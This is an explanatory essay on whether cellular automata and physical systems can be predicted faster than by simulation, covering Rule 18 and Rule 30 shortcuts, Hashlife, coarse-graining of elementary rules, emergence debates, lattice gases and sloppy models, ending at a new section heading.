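Some automata are easy to predict except in a few places. James Hanson and James Crutchfield developed a way to isolate those places by finding the regular background that an automaton settles into, filtering it out and following only the defects that are left. They applied it in *The Attractor-Basin Portrait of a Cellular Automaton* (1992) to Rule 18, under which a cell turns black only if it is white and exactly one of its neighbours is black. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* uses the same rule as an example of structure that people don't immediately see in a picture of the cells over time.

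From a disordered start, rows of Rule 18 separate into regions where every other cell is white and the cells in between can be either colour. Each of these unrestricted cells has white cells on both sides, so it is white at the next step. Each white cell between two unrestricted cells takes the XOR of their colours. The white and unrestricted positions therefore swap at every step, and the unrestricted cells follow Rule 90. A white row with a single black cell is one unbroken region of this kind, so from that start Rule 18 produces the same picture as Rule 90, and Lucas's theorem predicts it too.

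In a disordered row, one region may have its white cells in the even places and the next in the odd places. The boundary between them is a defect. Hanson and Crutchfield built small machines that read a row from left to right and mark each place where the pattern slips by a cell. They found that the defects move like random walkers and that two of them annihilate each other when they meet. After 10,000 steps, a defect has typically strayed about 100 cells from where it started, and their formula gives about one remaining defect for every 350 cells.

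The random walk is only a statistical description, though, and cannot predict where a particular defect will be. Rule 18 is deterministic, so each defect's path depends on the exact colours of the cells it meets. *Predicting Non-linear Cellular Automata Quickly by Decomposing Them into Linear Ones* (Moore and Pnin, 1997) shows how to compute that path by splitting the automaton into two layers. The first layer records which cells are black and follows addition modulo 2. The second records which region each black cell belongs to, and it is also additive once the first layer is known. For one defect, or for several that don't collide, a parallel computer can find the positions after *t* steps in time proportional to log² *t*.

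The method saves time by using many processors, not by doing less work, because it needs the first layer at every point of the triangle above the final cell, which is already about *t*² cells. When collisions form a chain in which each annihilation depends on the one before, Moore and Pnin could not see how to avoid going through them in order, and they left this as an open problem.

Prediction is simpler when the background repeats exactly, as in Rule 54. Defects in a repeating background often repeat too. These defects travel at a constant speed and can be treated as particles. A particle's starting position and speed determine its later positions until it hits something. *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata* (Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) proves a limit on how many different outcomes a collision between two such particles can have, so they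 can all be listed. For Rule 54, *A Language for Particle Interactions in Rule 54 and Other Cellular Automata* (Markus Redeker) gives formulas for the four most common particles and works out all the collisions between two particles. With such a list, a program can jump from one collision to the next without computing the rows in between.

Skipping the steps between collisions saves more work when there are fewer collisions. A nearly empty row may have only a few in a million steps. Rule 110 has particles of the same kind, but in Cook's construction their collisions carry out the computation, so skipping the steps between them still leaves the whole computation to do. This is also why a complete list of collisions is compatible with Rule 110 being P-complete.

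Someone also has to find the background first. *Visualizing computation in large-scale cellular automata* (2021) notes that Hanson and Crutchfield's method requires some reverse-engineering of each rule, and that automating this adds a lot of computation. The paper gets similar boundaries for Rule 18 from a simpler filter that looks for common patterns and needs no information about the rule. The filter makes the defects easier to see but doesn't predict where they go.

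### Hashlife

The methods so far all depend on knowing something about the rule. Bill Gosper's *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (1984) described a program, now called Hashlife, that looks for repetition in the run itself. Gosper used it on the Game of Life, in which each cell of a square grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

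Hashlife divides the grid into squares whose widths are powers of 2. It stores each square as a list of its four quadrants, and each quadrant in the same way, down to single cells. Identical squares share one record, wherever and whenever they occur. An empty grid 2³² cells wide, which has about 18 quintillion cells, therefore needs only 33 records, one for each size of square.

Each record can also store a result, which is what the middle of the square will look like some time later. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so a square 8 cells wide determines its central 4-by-4 square two steps later, and a square 256 cells wide determines its central 128-by-128 square 64 steps later. To compute a result for the first time, the program combines the results for squares half as wide. It uses nine overlapping squares for the first half of the period and four more for the second half.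 If the same square turns up again, the program looks up the result and skips those steps, and the number of steps skipped doubles each time the width doubles.

Hashlife greatly reduces the computation needed for suitable patterns. A breeder is a Life pattern whose population grows with the square of the number of steps. In a 2006 article for Dr. Dobb's, Tomas Rokicki reported that Hashlife ran a breeder for a trillion steps in less than a second and counted about 1.3 × 10²¹ live cells at the end, too many for any program to visit one at a time.

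In a disordered pattern, the same large square rarely appears twice. There are only 65,536 possible squares 4 cells wide, so those soon recur even in random noise. But there are about 18 quintillion possible squares 8 cells wide, and almost every one in a random region will be new. The program then has to compute the results itself, which it does inefficiently. Each of the thirteen half-size results covers an eighth as much space and time as the full one, so if none is already stored, the program does thirteen eighths of the necessary work at each doubling. Rokicki found that it usually starts out slower than an ordinary program and overtakes it later. Gosper saw the same thing with a pattern that moves across the grid and leaves debris behind it. His simulation's speed began doubling every two or three minutes only after the initial explosion had settled into a regular rhythm.

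Hashlife is exact and works for any starting pattern, but it isn't evidence against irreducibility in the Game of Life, because the Game of Life is universal and some starting patterns carry out computations with very little repetition. Hashlife shows that the amount of work can differ hugely between two starting patterns under the same rule.

### The regular edge of Rule 30

Rule 30 has a region of exact repetition as well. The first few cells of each row are predictable, and the reason they are predictable applies much further in. Consider the diagonal formed by the fifth cell of every row, or the sixth, or any other fixed position counted from the left edge. Because the edge moves one place left at each step, the next cell on a diagonal depends only on the present cell of that diagonal and the present cells of the two diagonals to its left. We can therefore work inwards from the edge:

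| Position from the left edge | Colour once it settles | Repeats every |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | black | 1 row |
| 3rd | white | 1 row |
| 4th | alternates | 2 rows |
| 5th | black | 1 row |
| 6th and 7th | alternate | 2 rows |
| 8th | white | 1 row |
| 9th | two black, then two white | 4 rows |

Since 1,000,000 is divisible by 4, row 1,000,000 begins in the same way as row 4, with 110010001.

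Every diagonal must eventually repeat. Suppose two adjacent diagonals both repeat every *P* rows. Then the diagonal to their right goes through the same series of updates every *P* rows, and together these updates either set a cell to a fixed colour, leave it unchanged or flip it. If they flip it, the diagonal repeats every 2*P* rows. Otherwise, it repeats every *P* rows. Cycle lengths are therefore 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a diagonal's cycle is never more than twice as long as the longer of the two cycles to its left.

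Every cell in the centre column lies on one of these diagonals, but the column crosses each diagonal before the diagonal starts to repeat, so the repetition can't be used to predict the column. The centre cell of row *t* lies on diagonal number *t* + 1, counting from the left edge. The boundary that Wolfram measured moves left by about a quarter of a cell per step, which implies that this diagonal starts to repeat only around row 1.34*t*. Wolfram calls slight regularities of this kind "superficial computational reducibility" and writes that systems with simple rules often have some.

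### Does looking complex mean being irreducible?

The successful shortcuts all summarise long stretches of a run and combine the summaries. For Rule 90, a single jump summarises 64 steps. In the rock, scissors, paper automaton, a stack holds everything that matters about the part of the row already read. In Hashlife, the summaries are the stored results. Nobody has found a comparable summary for the middle of Rule 30, where look-up tables soon become too large.

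People can't reliably see whether an automaton has such a summary. Suppose coin tosses decide the starting colours. Under Rule 90, any block of *n* cells has exactly four predecessors of *n* + 2 cells, because once we choose the first two cells of the predecessor, the rule fixes the others. The same is true of Rule 30 if we choose the last two cells and work leftwards. Under either rule, every block is therefore equally likely at every step, and each later row is statistically identical to a row of coin tosses. We can't tell from a single row which rule produced it, although Rule 90 has a fast exact shortcut and Rule 30 has no known one. Hanson and Crutchfield similarly called the computational complexity of Rule 18 and automata like it "more apparent than real".

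Counting additive rules supports Wolfram's suspicion that reducible systems that look complex are very rare. One in 32 of the elementary rules is additive, but if each new cell depends on five cells instead of three, only 32 of about 4.3 billion rules are, or one in 134 million. However, this count omits quasi-linear rules, and Moore and Pnin found a small family in which most rules are reducible. They considered four-state automata in which changing either parent always changes the new cell. All of these keep random rows random, so they should look disordered. Of the 24 essentially different rules of this type, 14 can be predicted very quickly in parallel, and Moore and Pnin conjecture that the other 10 are P-complete. The family has an unusual amount of algebraic structure as well as being small, so this result is weak evidence about natural systems.

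A complicated picture is therefore weak evidence of irreducibility, and failed attempts to find a shortcut are probably better evidence. Moore and Pnin tried their methods on Rules 22, 30 and 110 without success. They also noted a practical reason to look for a fast way to predict Rule 30. Wolfram had proposed using it to generate random numbers for cryptography, which would be unsafe if someone found a shortcut.

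## Does an irreducible automaton become simple when viewed coarsely?

The shortcuts for Rule 90 and the Game of Life give the exact colour of every cell, which is more detail than scientists usually want. Even if the middle of Rule 30's pattern has no shortcut, a coarser version of the pattern might follow its own simple rule.

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse-grained versions of all 256 elementary rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), and at greater length in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because even an irreducible automaton can be predictable when viewed coarsely. They treated "irreducible" as equivalent to "undecidable", and by that standard Rule 110 was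 the only elementary rule proven irreducible. But their predictable version of Rule 110 is almost empty, so it hardly supports their conclusion.

### How the test works

Coarse-graining an automaton means dividing the row into blocks of *N* cells and replacing each block with one coarse cell. A summary table gives the coarse colour for each possible block. One way to get the coarse row *N* steps later is to run the original automaton for *N* steps and summarise the result. The other is to summarise the starting row and run a coarse automaton for one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted a coarse-graining only if both ways gave the same row for every possible starting row. Because the match is exact, the coarse automaton never drifts from the original, however long it runs.

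A coarse step covers *N* original steps because influence travels at most one cell per step. After *N* steps, a block depends only on itself and its two neighbouring blocks, so the coarse rule has a three-cell neighbourhood, like the elementary rules, and is easy to compare with them.

Rule 90 passes the test with *N* = 2 if the summary is the XOR of the two cells in each block. After two steps of Rule 90, each cell is the XOR of the cells two places to its left and right. Each block's new summary is therefore the XOR of the two neighbouring blocks' old summaries, so the summaries follow Rule 90 at twice the scale. Every additive automaton with a prime number of colours reproduces itself in a similar way.

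Most summaries fail because two starting rows that look the same after summarising can differ, *N* steps later, in the coarse colour of some block. The coarse row then doesn't contain enough information to determine the next one, so no coarse rule exists. Israeli and Goldenfeld also excluded summaries that give every block the same colour, since these always pass.

Coarse-graining allows every starting row but drops some of the information in it. A complicated automaton can also behave like a simple one embedded in it if we keep all the information but allow only some starting rows. *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2021) orders the elementary rules by these embeddings, and *Simulation Limitations of Affine Cellular Automata* (2023) counts both methods as ways for one automaton to simulate another. The two methods correspond to the two forms a pocket of reducibility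 can take, which are a predictable aspect of the system and a predictable set of starting states.

### From Rule 146 to Rule 128

Under Rule 146, a cell turns black if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001, and the resulting rows look disordered. Israeli and Goldenfeld took *N* = 3 and made a coarse cell black only if all three cells in its block were black. The coarse rule was Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Black patches therefore shrink from both ends until they vanish.

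We can check this by hand. Suppose three neighbouring cells are black. If the first came from 100, the second cell's neighbourhood begins with 00, so it must be 001. The third cell's neighbourhood then begins with 01, which always gives white. If the first came from 001, the second cell's neighbourhood begins with 01, so the second cell would be white. The first cell must therefore have come from 111, which forces the other two to have come from 111 as well. So three black cells require five black cells one step earlier, seven before that and nine before that. A block is all black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all black at the start, which is Rule 128.

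This summary drops a lot of information because it gives seven of the eight possible blocks the same value. Israeli and Goldenfeld swapped one of these seven blocks for another in a starting row and compared the two runs of Rule 146. The difference between the runs spread without limit in a complicated pattern, while the coarse rows stayed identical. They call this kind of dropped information relevant because it affects what the original automaton does later.

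The part that remains soon becomes nearly blank, because no new run of three black cells can form and the existing runs shrink. Three given cells are all black after ten steps only if 23 cells were black at the start, which has a probability of about one in 8 million if coin tosses decide the starting colours. Rules 146 and 18 differ only in what follows 111, so Rule 146 behaves like Rule 18 wherever the black runs have disappeared. The coarse automaton predicts how the last black runs vanish but omits the Rule 18 pattern, with its wandering defects, that continues afterwards.

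Rule 146 also has coarse-grainings that drop only irrelevant information. If two blocks produce identical results after *N* steps whatever their neighbours are, merging them loses nothing that affects the future. With *N* = 11, Israeli and Goldenfeld eliminated 652 of the 2,048 possible blocks this way. But storing one of the remaining 1,396 colours takes only about 5 per cent less memory than storing the original block, and the coarse rule, written out as a table, has about 2.7 billion entries. The coarse automaton is also as complicated as Rule 146.

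### The results for all 256 rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every two-colour summary for blocks of up to four cells (65,534 of them for four-cell blocks). For larger blocks, they gave two block patterns the same colour, then merged other colours as the test required until the summary passed or only one colour remained. They found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. They never found a simple rule that became complicated when coarse-grained.

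They had expected successes to be rare, because a summary has to satisfy far more conditions than it has entries to adjust. They found two-colour summaries for only about one in 16 million random four-colour rules. But at *N* = 2, where the block version of an elementary rule is also a four-colour rule, about a third of the elementary rules had one.

Some of the coarse descriptions are ones a person might choose. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Counting the cars in each two-cell block gives a three-colour automaton in which white marks empty road, black marks jams and grey mostly marks free-flowing traffic.

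A coarse picture that passes the test may not be this informative. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney use mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, to show how coarse-grainings relate to emergent structure. *Visualizing computation in large-scale cellular automata* applies a filter to Rule 18 without using the exact test or looking for a coarse rule.

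### Rule 110 and its missing patterns

Rule 110 reduces to Rule 0, under which every cell turns white at the first step and stays white. Israeli and Goldenfeld used *N* = 5 and a summary that makes a coarse cell black if its block is 01010 and white otherwise. This works because 01010 is a Garden of Eden pattern, meaning that it can occur in a starting row but Rule 110 can never produce it.

Rule 110 cannot produce the sequence 01010, where 0 is a white cell and 1 is a black cell. A white cell comes from 111, 100 or 000. If it comes from 100 or 000, the next cell's neighbourhood begins with 00, so that cell can only be black if it comes from 001. The cell after that then comes from 010 or 011, which both give black. White, black, white must therefore come from 111, 110 and 100, in that order. The second white cell then comes from 100, so by the same reasoning it cannot be followed by black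 and then white.

The coarse automaton predicts only that 01010 will not reappear. It contains no information about the particles whose collisions carry out Rule 110's computations. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this reduction trivial, since any irreversible system has configurations it cannot produce.

With *N* = 21, leaving out the blocks that can no longer occur shrinks the table to about 3 per cent of its full size. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that this reduces the work by a constant factor at each block size and does not make Rule 110 decidable. Like Rule 146, Rule 110 has coarse-grainings that lose only irrelevant information. At *N* = 12 these remove 1,131 of the 4,096 blocks, which saves about 4 per cent of the memory per block. The resulting system is as complicated as Rule 110.

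Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a better example in a 14-colour automaton that Albert and Culik had designed to be universal. The design leaves part of the rule table unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by making a cell keep its colour. With *N* = 2, the automaton then reduces to one with four colours in which every cell keeps its colour for ever. The coarse picture shows three types of persistent structure instead of being blank, which makes this a stronger case than Rule 110. However, the result depends on how they filled the gaps, and the coarse automaton can predict only that certain features of the starting row will never change.

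In the 2004 paper they also built an automaton in which each cell has a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that independently follows Rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves Rule 128, which is easy to predict but not trivial. This proves that a universal automaton can have a predictable coarse description, but only by combining a hard system with an easy one that doesn't interact with it.

If the coarse automaton is easy to predict and we can read the answer to a question off the coarse row, the question was already easy. So coarse-graining can uncover easy questions about a universal automaton, but no choice of summary makes the outcome of a hard computation easy to find.

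### Why 16 rules are exceptions

The exceptions have something in common that excludes the easy reduction to Rule 0:

| Rule | New colour of a cell | Cell that always makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | left |
| 45 | left XOR (centre OR NOT right) | left |
| 106 | right XOR (left AND centre) | right |
| 154 | right XOR (left AND NOT centre) | right |

Mathematicians call rules like these permutive. Changing the cell in the last column always changes the result, whatever the other two cells are. Every block therefore has predecessors any number of steps back, just as under Rule 90, and there are no Garden of Eden patterns of any length. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, note that a rule can reduce to Rule 0, or to the all-black Rule 255, only if some block never occurs, so the 16 exceptions can't reduce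 to either at any block size.

This accounts for the whole split between 240 and 16. In 28 elementary rules, changing the left cell always changes the result, or changing the right cell always does. Twelve of these have coarse-grainings because they are additive, or additive with black and white swapped. The other 16 are the exceptions. All 28 can produce every block, and only two other elementary rules can: Rule 204, which copies each cell, and Rule 51, which flips each cell. Both also have coarse-grainings. The remaining 226 rules all have Garden of Eden patterns, so each reduces to Rule 0 at some block size.

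The figure of 240 is therefore weak evidence about which rules are hard to predict. The 240 include Rule 110, which is universal, while the 16 exceptions include Rule 154, which belongs to the orderly class 2. The exceptions have no Garden of Eden patterns, but this doesn't prove that they have no coarse-graining, since Rule 90 also lacks these patterns and can be coarse-grained. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had found no coarse-graining for the 16 because they lacked the computing power.

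### Later searches

Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, developed a faster search and found that rules with a coarse-graining increasingly outnumber rules without one as the blocks get larger. They call a rule without a coarse-graining irreducible, which differs from Wolfram's use of the word. Dzwinel and Magiera (2015), in *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found*, then claimed that such rules exist. Since the other 240 rules all have coarse-grainings, any such rule must be one of the 16. If the claim is correct, at least some of the 16 have no coarse-graining at any block size.

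Song and Grochow cite that paper but still list as an open question whether the 16 rules have coarse-grainings. They say the earlier search went up to blocks of seven cells. A search up to a fixed block size can't rule out coarse-grainings with larger blocks, so showing that a rule has none would require a mathematical proof.

Their own search took a pair of elementary rules and looked for a summary that reduced one to the other. At *N* = 7 there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible summaries, far too many to try one at a time. Song and Grochow's program instead assigns coarse colours to blocks one by one and backs up as soon as two assignments conflict. An early conflict eliminates a huge number of summaries at once, so the whole search up to *N* = 7 ran on a laptop. It found 56 new coarse-grainings at *N* = 5 and 6 and none at *N* = 7. Sorting them by the coarse rule shows how simple the results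 are:

| Coarse rule | What it does | New coarse-grainings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 255 | Makes every cell the same colour | 32 |
| 204 | Copies every cell | 12 |
| 51 | Flips every cell at each step | 4 |
| 128 and 254 | Shrinks patches of one colour until they vanish | 4 |
| 170 and 240 | Moves the whole row one place sideways | 4 |

More than half of the new coarse-grainings depend only on missing blocks. One of the more interesting new ones reduces Rule 22, which Moore and Pnin had been unable to predict quickly, to Rule 128 or its colour-swapped form, Rule 254. For the 16 exceptions, the search ruled out every two-colour coarse-graining up to block size *N* = 7, but it did not rule out larger blocks or coarse automata with more colours.

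Song and Grochow also found no coarse-graining up to *N* = 7 for Rules 37, 91, 164 and 218, and presumed that these rules needed larger blocks. A counting argument shows that they were right. Rule 37 gives black for three of the eight neighbourhoods, so it turns a random row into one that is about three-eighths black. But most long blocks are about half black. A block of *n* cells comes from *n* + 2 cells in the row above, so there are only four times as many possible predecessors as blocks. If every block had a predecessor, nearly a quarter of the possible predecessors would have to produce blocks that are about half black, but almost none do. So some blocks have no predecessor, and Rule 37 reduces to Rule 0 once *N* is large enough. The same argument works for the other three rules.

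### Do almost all rules simplify at a large enough scale?

Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that success becomes almost certain as the blocks grow, because the rule for large blocks "does not contain enough information to be complex at large scales." For an elementary rule, the table for two-cell blocks has 64 entries of two bits each, or 128 bits. The table for four-cell blocks has 16,384 bits, and the one for seven-cell blocks has about 15 million. But a short program can generate any of these tables from the eight bits of the original rule. The table's Kolmogorov complexity therefore hardly grows with block size, and as a share of the table's length it quickly approaches zero.

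They proved only the upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity. They conjectured that such a regular table will probably have a valid summary, and supported this with numerical experiments.

In one experiment, they tested 10,000 random rules for each combination of block size and number of colours. The fraction of rules with at least one missing block approached one as the blocks grew. In another, they generated random rule tables with a controlled amount of regularity. They chose the first few bits at random and calculated each later bit from the ones just before it, using a randomly chosen function. More regular tables had a two-colour summary more often, and the success rate approached 100 per cent for the most regular ones. Many of the rules that passed behaved in complicated ways.

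The experiment on missing blocks is less impressive than it sounds. A random rule table rarely has equal numbers of entries of each colour, and by the counting argument for Rule 37, any imbalance means that some blocks never occur. Almost every rule may well reduce to Rule 0 at some scale, but this reduction only gives a blank coarse picture.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to exclude such cases from the other experiment by repeating it with summaries that make exactly half of the colours black. The success rate again rose with regularity. This restriction excludes some trivial cases, but not all. If half or more of the colours never occur after the first step, a summary can put all the remaining colours in the same half, and the coarse row still becomes uniform.

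The argument also can't explain the exceptions. The limit on Kolmogorov complexity is the same for all 256 elementary rules, so the large-block table for Rule 30 is as compressible as the one for Rule 110. A short description of the large-scale rule therefore doesn't guarantee a coarse view that is easy to predict. A result about almost all rules can also fail for a particular rule.

### What this means for prediction and emergence

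The philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi uses coarse-graining in a broader argument about what irreducibility implies. In *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), he considers what Wolfram's claim might mean and concludes that irreducibility rules out only prediction that covers all cases, extends over unlimited time or is perfectly precise.

If irreducibility rests on the halting problem, it rules out a single method that works for every input, but several methods could still cover most inputs between them. If it concerns how fast the work grows, it guarantees a delay only in very long runs. In his example of counting bacteria, a program whose work doubles each generation is faster, up to about the tenth generation, than one whose work grows linearly with the number of generations but has more overhead. If it means that an exact answer would take too long to compute, an approximate answer may still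 be quick to find. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grainings as an example.

Real predictions never meet such perfect standards. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which for two outcomes runs from 0 for certain and correct predictions to 2 for certain and wrong ones. Suppose it rains on ten days in a row and two forecasters each get six days right. If one always claims 60 per cent confidence and the other always claims 90 per cent, the first scores 0.48 and the second 0.66. Predictive success is a matter of degree, and Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that an irreducible system can still be predictable enough for any practical purpose.

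His target is a family of theories about emergence, the appearance of large-scale behaviour that is hard to predict from a system's parts. The philosopher Mark Bedau holds that a phenomenon is emergent if it can be derived only by simulating the interactions that produce it. For example, a formula gives the position of a pendulum at any time, but no such formula exists for the ball in a pinball machine. Bedau uses irreducibility to argue that the need to simulate comes from the system itself and not just from a gap in our knowledge, so no one could ever find a shortcut.

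Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that Bedau faces a dilemma. If emergence means that perfect prediction is impossible without simulation, every physical system is emergent, because nobody predicts anything perfectly. If a good approximation counts as prediction, irreducibility no longer rules out prediction. He thinks Bedau's later emphasis on "accurate and complete" derivation commits Bedau to the first option, which makes emergence trivial.

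Philippe Huneman adds the condition that an emergent phenomenon must show stable regularities at a larger scale. On his account, the small-scale behaviour is irreducible, but the irreducibility disappears at the larger scale through something like coarse-graining. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that irreducibility doesn't guarantee unpredictability at the small scale either. He finds it more promising to say that phenomena are emergent to different degrees, depending on how much coarse-graining it takes to make them predictable. But irreducibility provides no way to measure those degrees, and an existing proposal to measure them by counting the computation needed gives answers that depend on the formal language used to describe the system.

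The general argument is convincing about what irreducibility guarantees, but the appeal to coarse-graining is much weaker. Tabatabaei Ghomi claims that coarse-graining removes irreducibility, however we define it, and his example is the reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0. Israeli and Goldenfeld's results contradict this as a general claim, since the coarse-grainings of Rule 110 that drop only irrelevant information are as complicated as the original. For Rule 30, nobody has found a coarse-graining. And a theory like Huneman's requires large-scale regularities that people would notice and want to explain, which the blank rows of Rule 0 do not provide.

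His argument doesn't depend on that example, because he only has to show that irreducibility doesn't rule out approximate prediction. Whether anyone can make such predictions varies from system to system. Accepting approximate predictions hasn't helped with the centre column of Rule 30. Always giving black and white equal odds for the centre cell gets a Brier score of 0.5, and no known quick method does noticeably better.

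Missing patterns are also unlikely to explain why coarse descriptions work in physics. The laws of classical mechanics are reversible, and in a reversible automaton every row has exactly one predecessor, so there are no Garden of Eden patterns. *Coarse Graining of Partitioned Cellular Automata* (Costa and de Melo, 2019) extended coarse-graining to a type of automaton that makes it easy to build in reversibility and conserved quantities. It tested the method on lattice gases, which model a fluid as particles moving between the points of a grid. Any useful coarse-graining of a reversible lattice gas has to come from regularities in how the particles move and collide.

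## Why do a few variables often suffice for physical systems?

A room of 40 cubic metres contains about 10²⁷ air molecules, and even someone who knew the exact laws of motion couldn't track them for long. A molecule travels about two hundred times its own width between collisions, and each collision multiplies an error in its position by roughly two hundred. An error of a billionth of a molecule's width grows to the size of the molecule in about four collisions, or less than a billionth of a second. Yet, as Sornette and Osorio (2010) point out in *Prediction*, the gas as a whole obeys *pV* = *nRT*, where *p* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *T* the temperature, *n* the amount of gas and *R* a constant.

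Averaging explains why such large-scale quantities are steady. If each of *N* molecules is equally likely to be in either half of the room, the number in the left half typically differs from *N*/2 by about half the square root of *N*. This difference is 10 per cent of *N*/2 for 100 molecules, but only about one part in 30 trillion for 10²⁷.

But averaging doesn't explain why some averages follow laws of their own. In a gas, they do because collisions conserve total mass, momentum and energy, even though they quickly scramble the directions of individual molecules. If one region has extra momentum, collisions can only pass the excess on to neighbouring regions, which takes far longer than a single collision. The density, flow velocity and temperature of each region therefore change slowly, and continue to do so long after collisions have scrambled everything else about the starting state.

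### Fluids made from cellular automata

Lattice gases are simple enough to show this step by step. Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau introduced one, the HPP rule, in the 1970s. As Boghosian explains in *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata*, each point of a square grid holds up to four particles, with at most one moving in each direction. At every step, the particles at each point collide, and then each moves one place in its direction of travel. If exactly two particles meet head-on, both turn at right angles. Otherwise, the particles pass straight through.

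Conservation of particle number and momentum almost completely determines these collisions. A point has 16 possible states, because each of the four directions either has a particle or doesn't. The only two states with the same number of particles and the same total momentum are the two head-on pairs, which are at right angles to each other and both have zero momentum. A collision can therefore turn one head-on pair into the other, but every other collision has to leave the state unchanged.

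The HPP rule conserves too many quantities to behave like a real fluid. A head-on collision either removes two particles with opposite momentum from a row or adds two. The total horizontal momentum of each row therefore never changes, nor does the total vertical momentum of each column. In a real fluid, a fast layer drags along the slower layers beside it, but an HPP row can't pass any horizontal momentum to its neighbours.

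Square grids also make the flow depend on direction. How a lattice gas carries momentum depends on a sum over the directions in which its particles can move. Each direction contributes the fourth power of the cosine of the angle between it and the flow. With four directions, the sum is 2 for a flow along the grid and 1 for a flow along a diagonal. With six directions, 60 degrees apart, it is 2.25 whichever way the fluid flows.

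In 1986 Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau used six directions of particle motion in a model now called FHP. According to Frisch (2009), in *Lattice Boltzmann*, it was the first lattice gas with proven Navier–Stokes dynamics, meaning that its averages follow the standard equations for viscous flow. In Vesely's tutorial *Hydrodynamics*, the number of particles gives the density, and the sum of their velocities gives the local flow. In a region of a million points, one number for density and two for flow replace six million bits.

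These averages don't pass the exact test that Israeli and Goldenfeld applied to elementary automata, since two starting states with the same averages can behave differently. In *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, Moore and Nordahl arranged the starting states of lattice gases so that particle collisions carry out logic. A particle moving up a certain path stands for "true", and its absence stands for "false". To compute "*a* and *b*", the particle for each input hits one moving down, which produces a particle moving sideways. If both *a* and *b* are present, the two sideways particles collide and send a new particle upwards. A similar arrangement computes "not", which let them build any logic circuit. They thus proved that predicting individual particles is P-complete for both HPP and a version of FHP that includes stationary particles.

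The averages can still be easy to predict. Moore and Nordahl give the example of a universal automaton whose particles behave like billiard balls. Its averages follow the heat equation, which is easy to solve. A fast method for predicting the particles would also give a fast method for predicting the fluid, but the reverse isn't true. Moore and Nordahl suspected but did not prove that turbulent flow has no shortcut either. The Navier–Stokes equations replace the particles with a few variables at each place, but describing a turbulent flow requires tracking those variables at a great many places.

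### Why most microscopic details stop mattering

Fluids made of very different molecules obey the same equations, with different values for a few constants such as viscosity. Physicists use a method called renormalisation to work out which details of a model still matter at large scales. They remove the smallest-scale detail, find the rule that the remaining variables follow, and repeat. Parameters whose influence persists or grows are called relevant, and those whose influence fades are called irrelevant.

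Magnets are the standard example. A magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature *T*c. At a temperature *T* just below this, the magnetisation is proportional to (*T*c − *T*) raised to a fixed power. In three dimensions this power is about 0.33 if each atom's magnet can only point up or down, and about 0.36 if it can point in any direction. Boghosian explains that the power should depend only on the number of dimensions and on symmetries such as these, so a crude model can give the right value for a real material.

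In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) measured how this happens. In their first model, particles hop along a line, and at each step a particle stays where it is or moves up to three places either way. Seven parameters give the probabilities. If all seven are 1/7, the average squared hop is (0 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 + 9)/7 = 4. If particles never move exactly two places and the other five options each have probability 1/5, the average squared hop is (0 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 9)/5, which is also 4.

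After one step, these two models are easy to tell apart, because only the first can put a particle two places from the start. After 100 steps, both give nearly the same bell curve, with a typical distance of 20 places from the start, and their heights at the centre differ by about 0.04 per cent. By then, the average hop and the average squared hop determine almost everything an observer can see, so these two quantities are effectively enough to replace the seven parameters.

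Machta and colleagues quantified this with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the expected observations change when the parameters change slightly. Each eigenvalue of the matrix is a number that gives the strength of this effect for one combination of parameters. In the hopping model, the eigenvalues are all equal after one step but spread over many orders of magnitude after several. If one eigenvalue is 10 billion times smaller than another, measuring its combination equally well takes 10 billion times as much data. Models with a spread like this are called sloppy, because most combinations can be badly wrong without affecting the predictions much.

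The second model was a 64-by-64 grid of up-or-down magnets at its critical temperature, with 13 parameters for an external magnetic field and the interactions between nearby magnets. Machta and colleagues kept only the magnets on the black squares of a checkerboard, then half of those, and so on. Two eigenvalues hardly shrank, while the others shrank at each stage. Those two correspond to the temperature and the external field, which renormalisation classes as relevant.

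Neither model is sloppy when an observer sees all the microscopic detail, so sloppiness depends on what people measure as well as on the system. The same pattern of eigenvalues appears in models of radioactive decay and of signalling inside cells. However, Machta and colleagues caution that many models outside physics have no clear gap between small and large scales, so there is no systematic way to coarsen them. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) proposes simplifying such models by moving to the edge of the range of predictions they can make. For example, if a chemical reaction is so fast that its exact rate makes no visible difference, a modeller can treat it as instantaneous and drop the rate. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Machta and Sethna, 2021) reviews ways to find these edges.

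Sloppiness is good evidence that a model needs few parameters, but parameters are not the same as variables. The grid of magnets has only two important parameters at large scales, yet Machta and colleagues still had to simulate its 4,096 magnets. A model can therefore need very few parameters and still be slow to predict.

### When a network has few independent inputs

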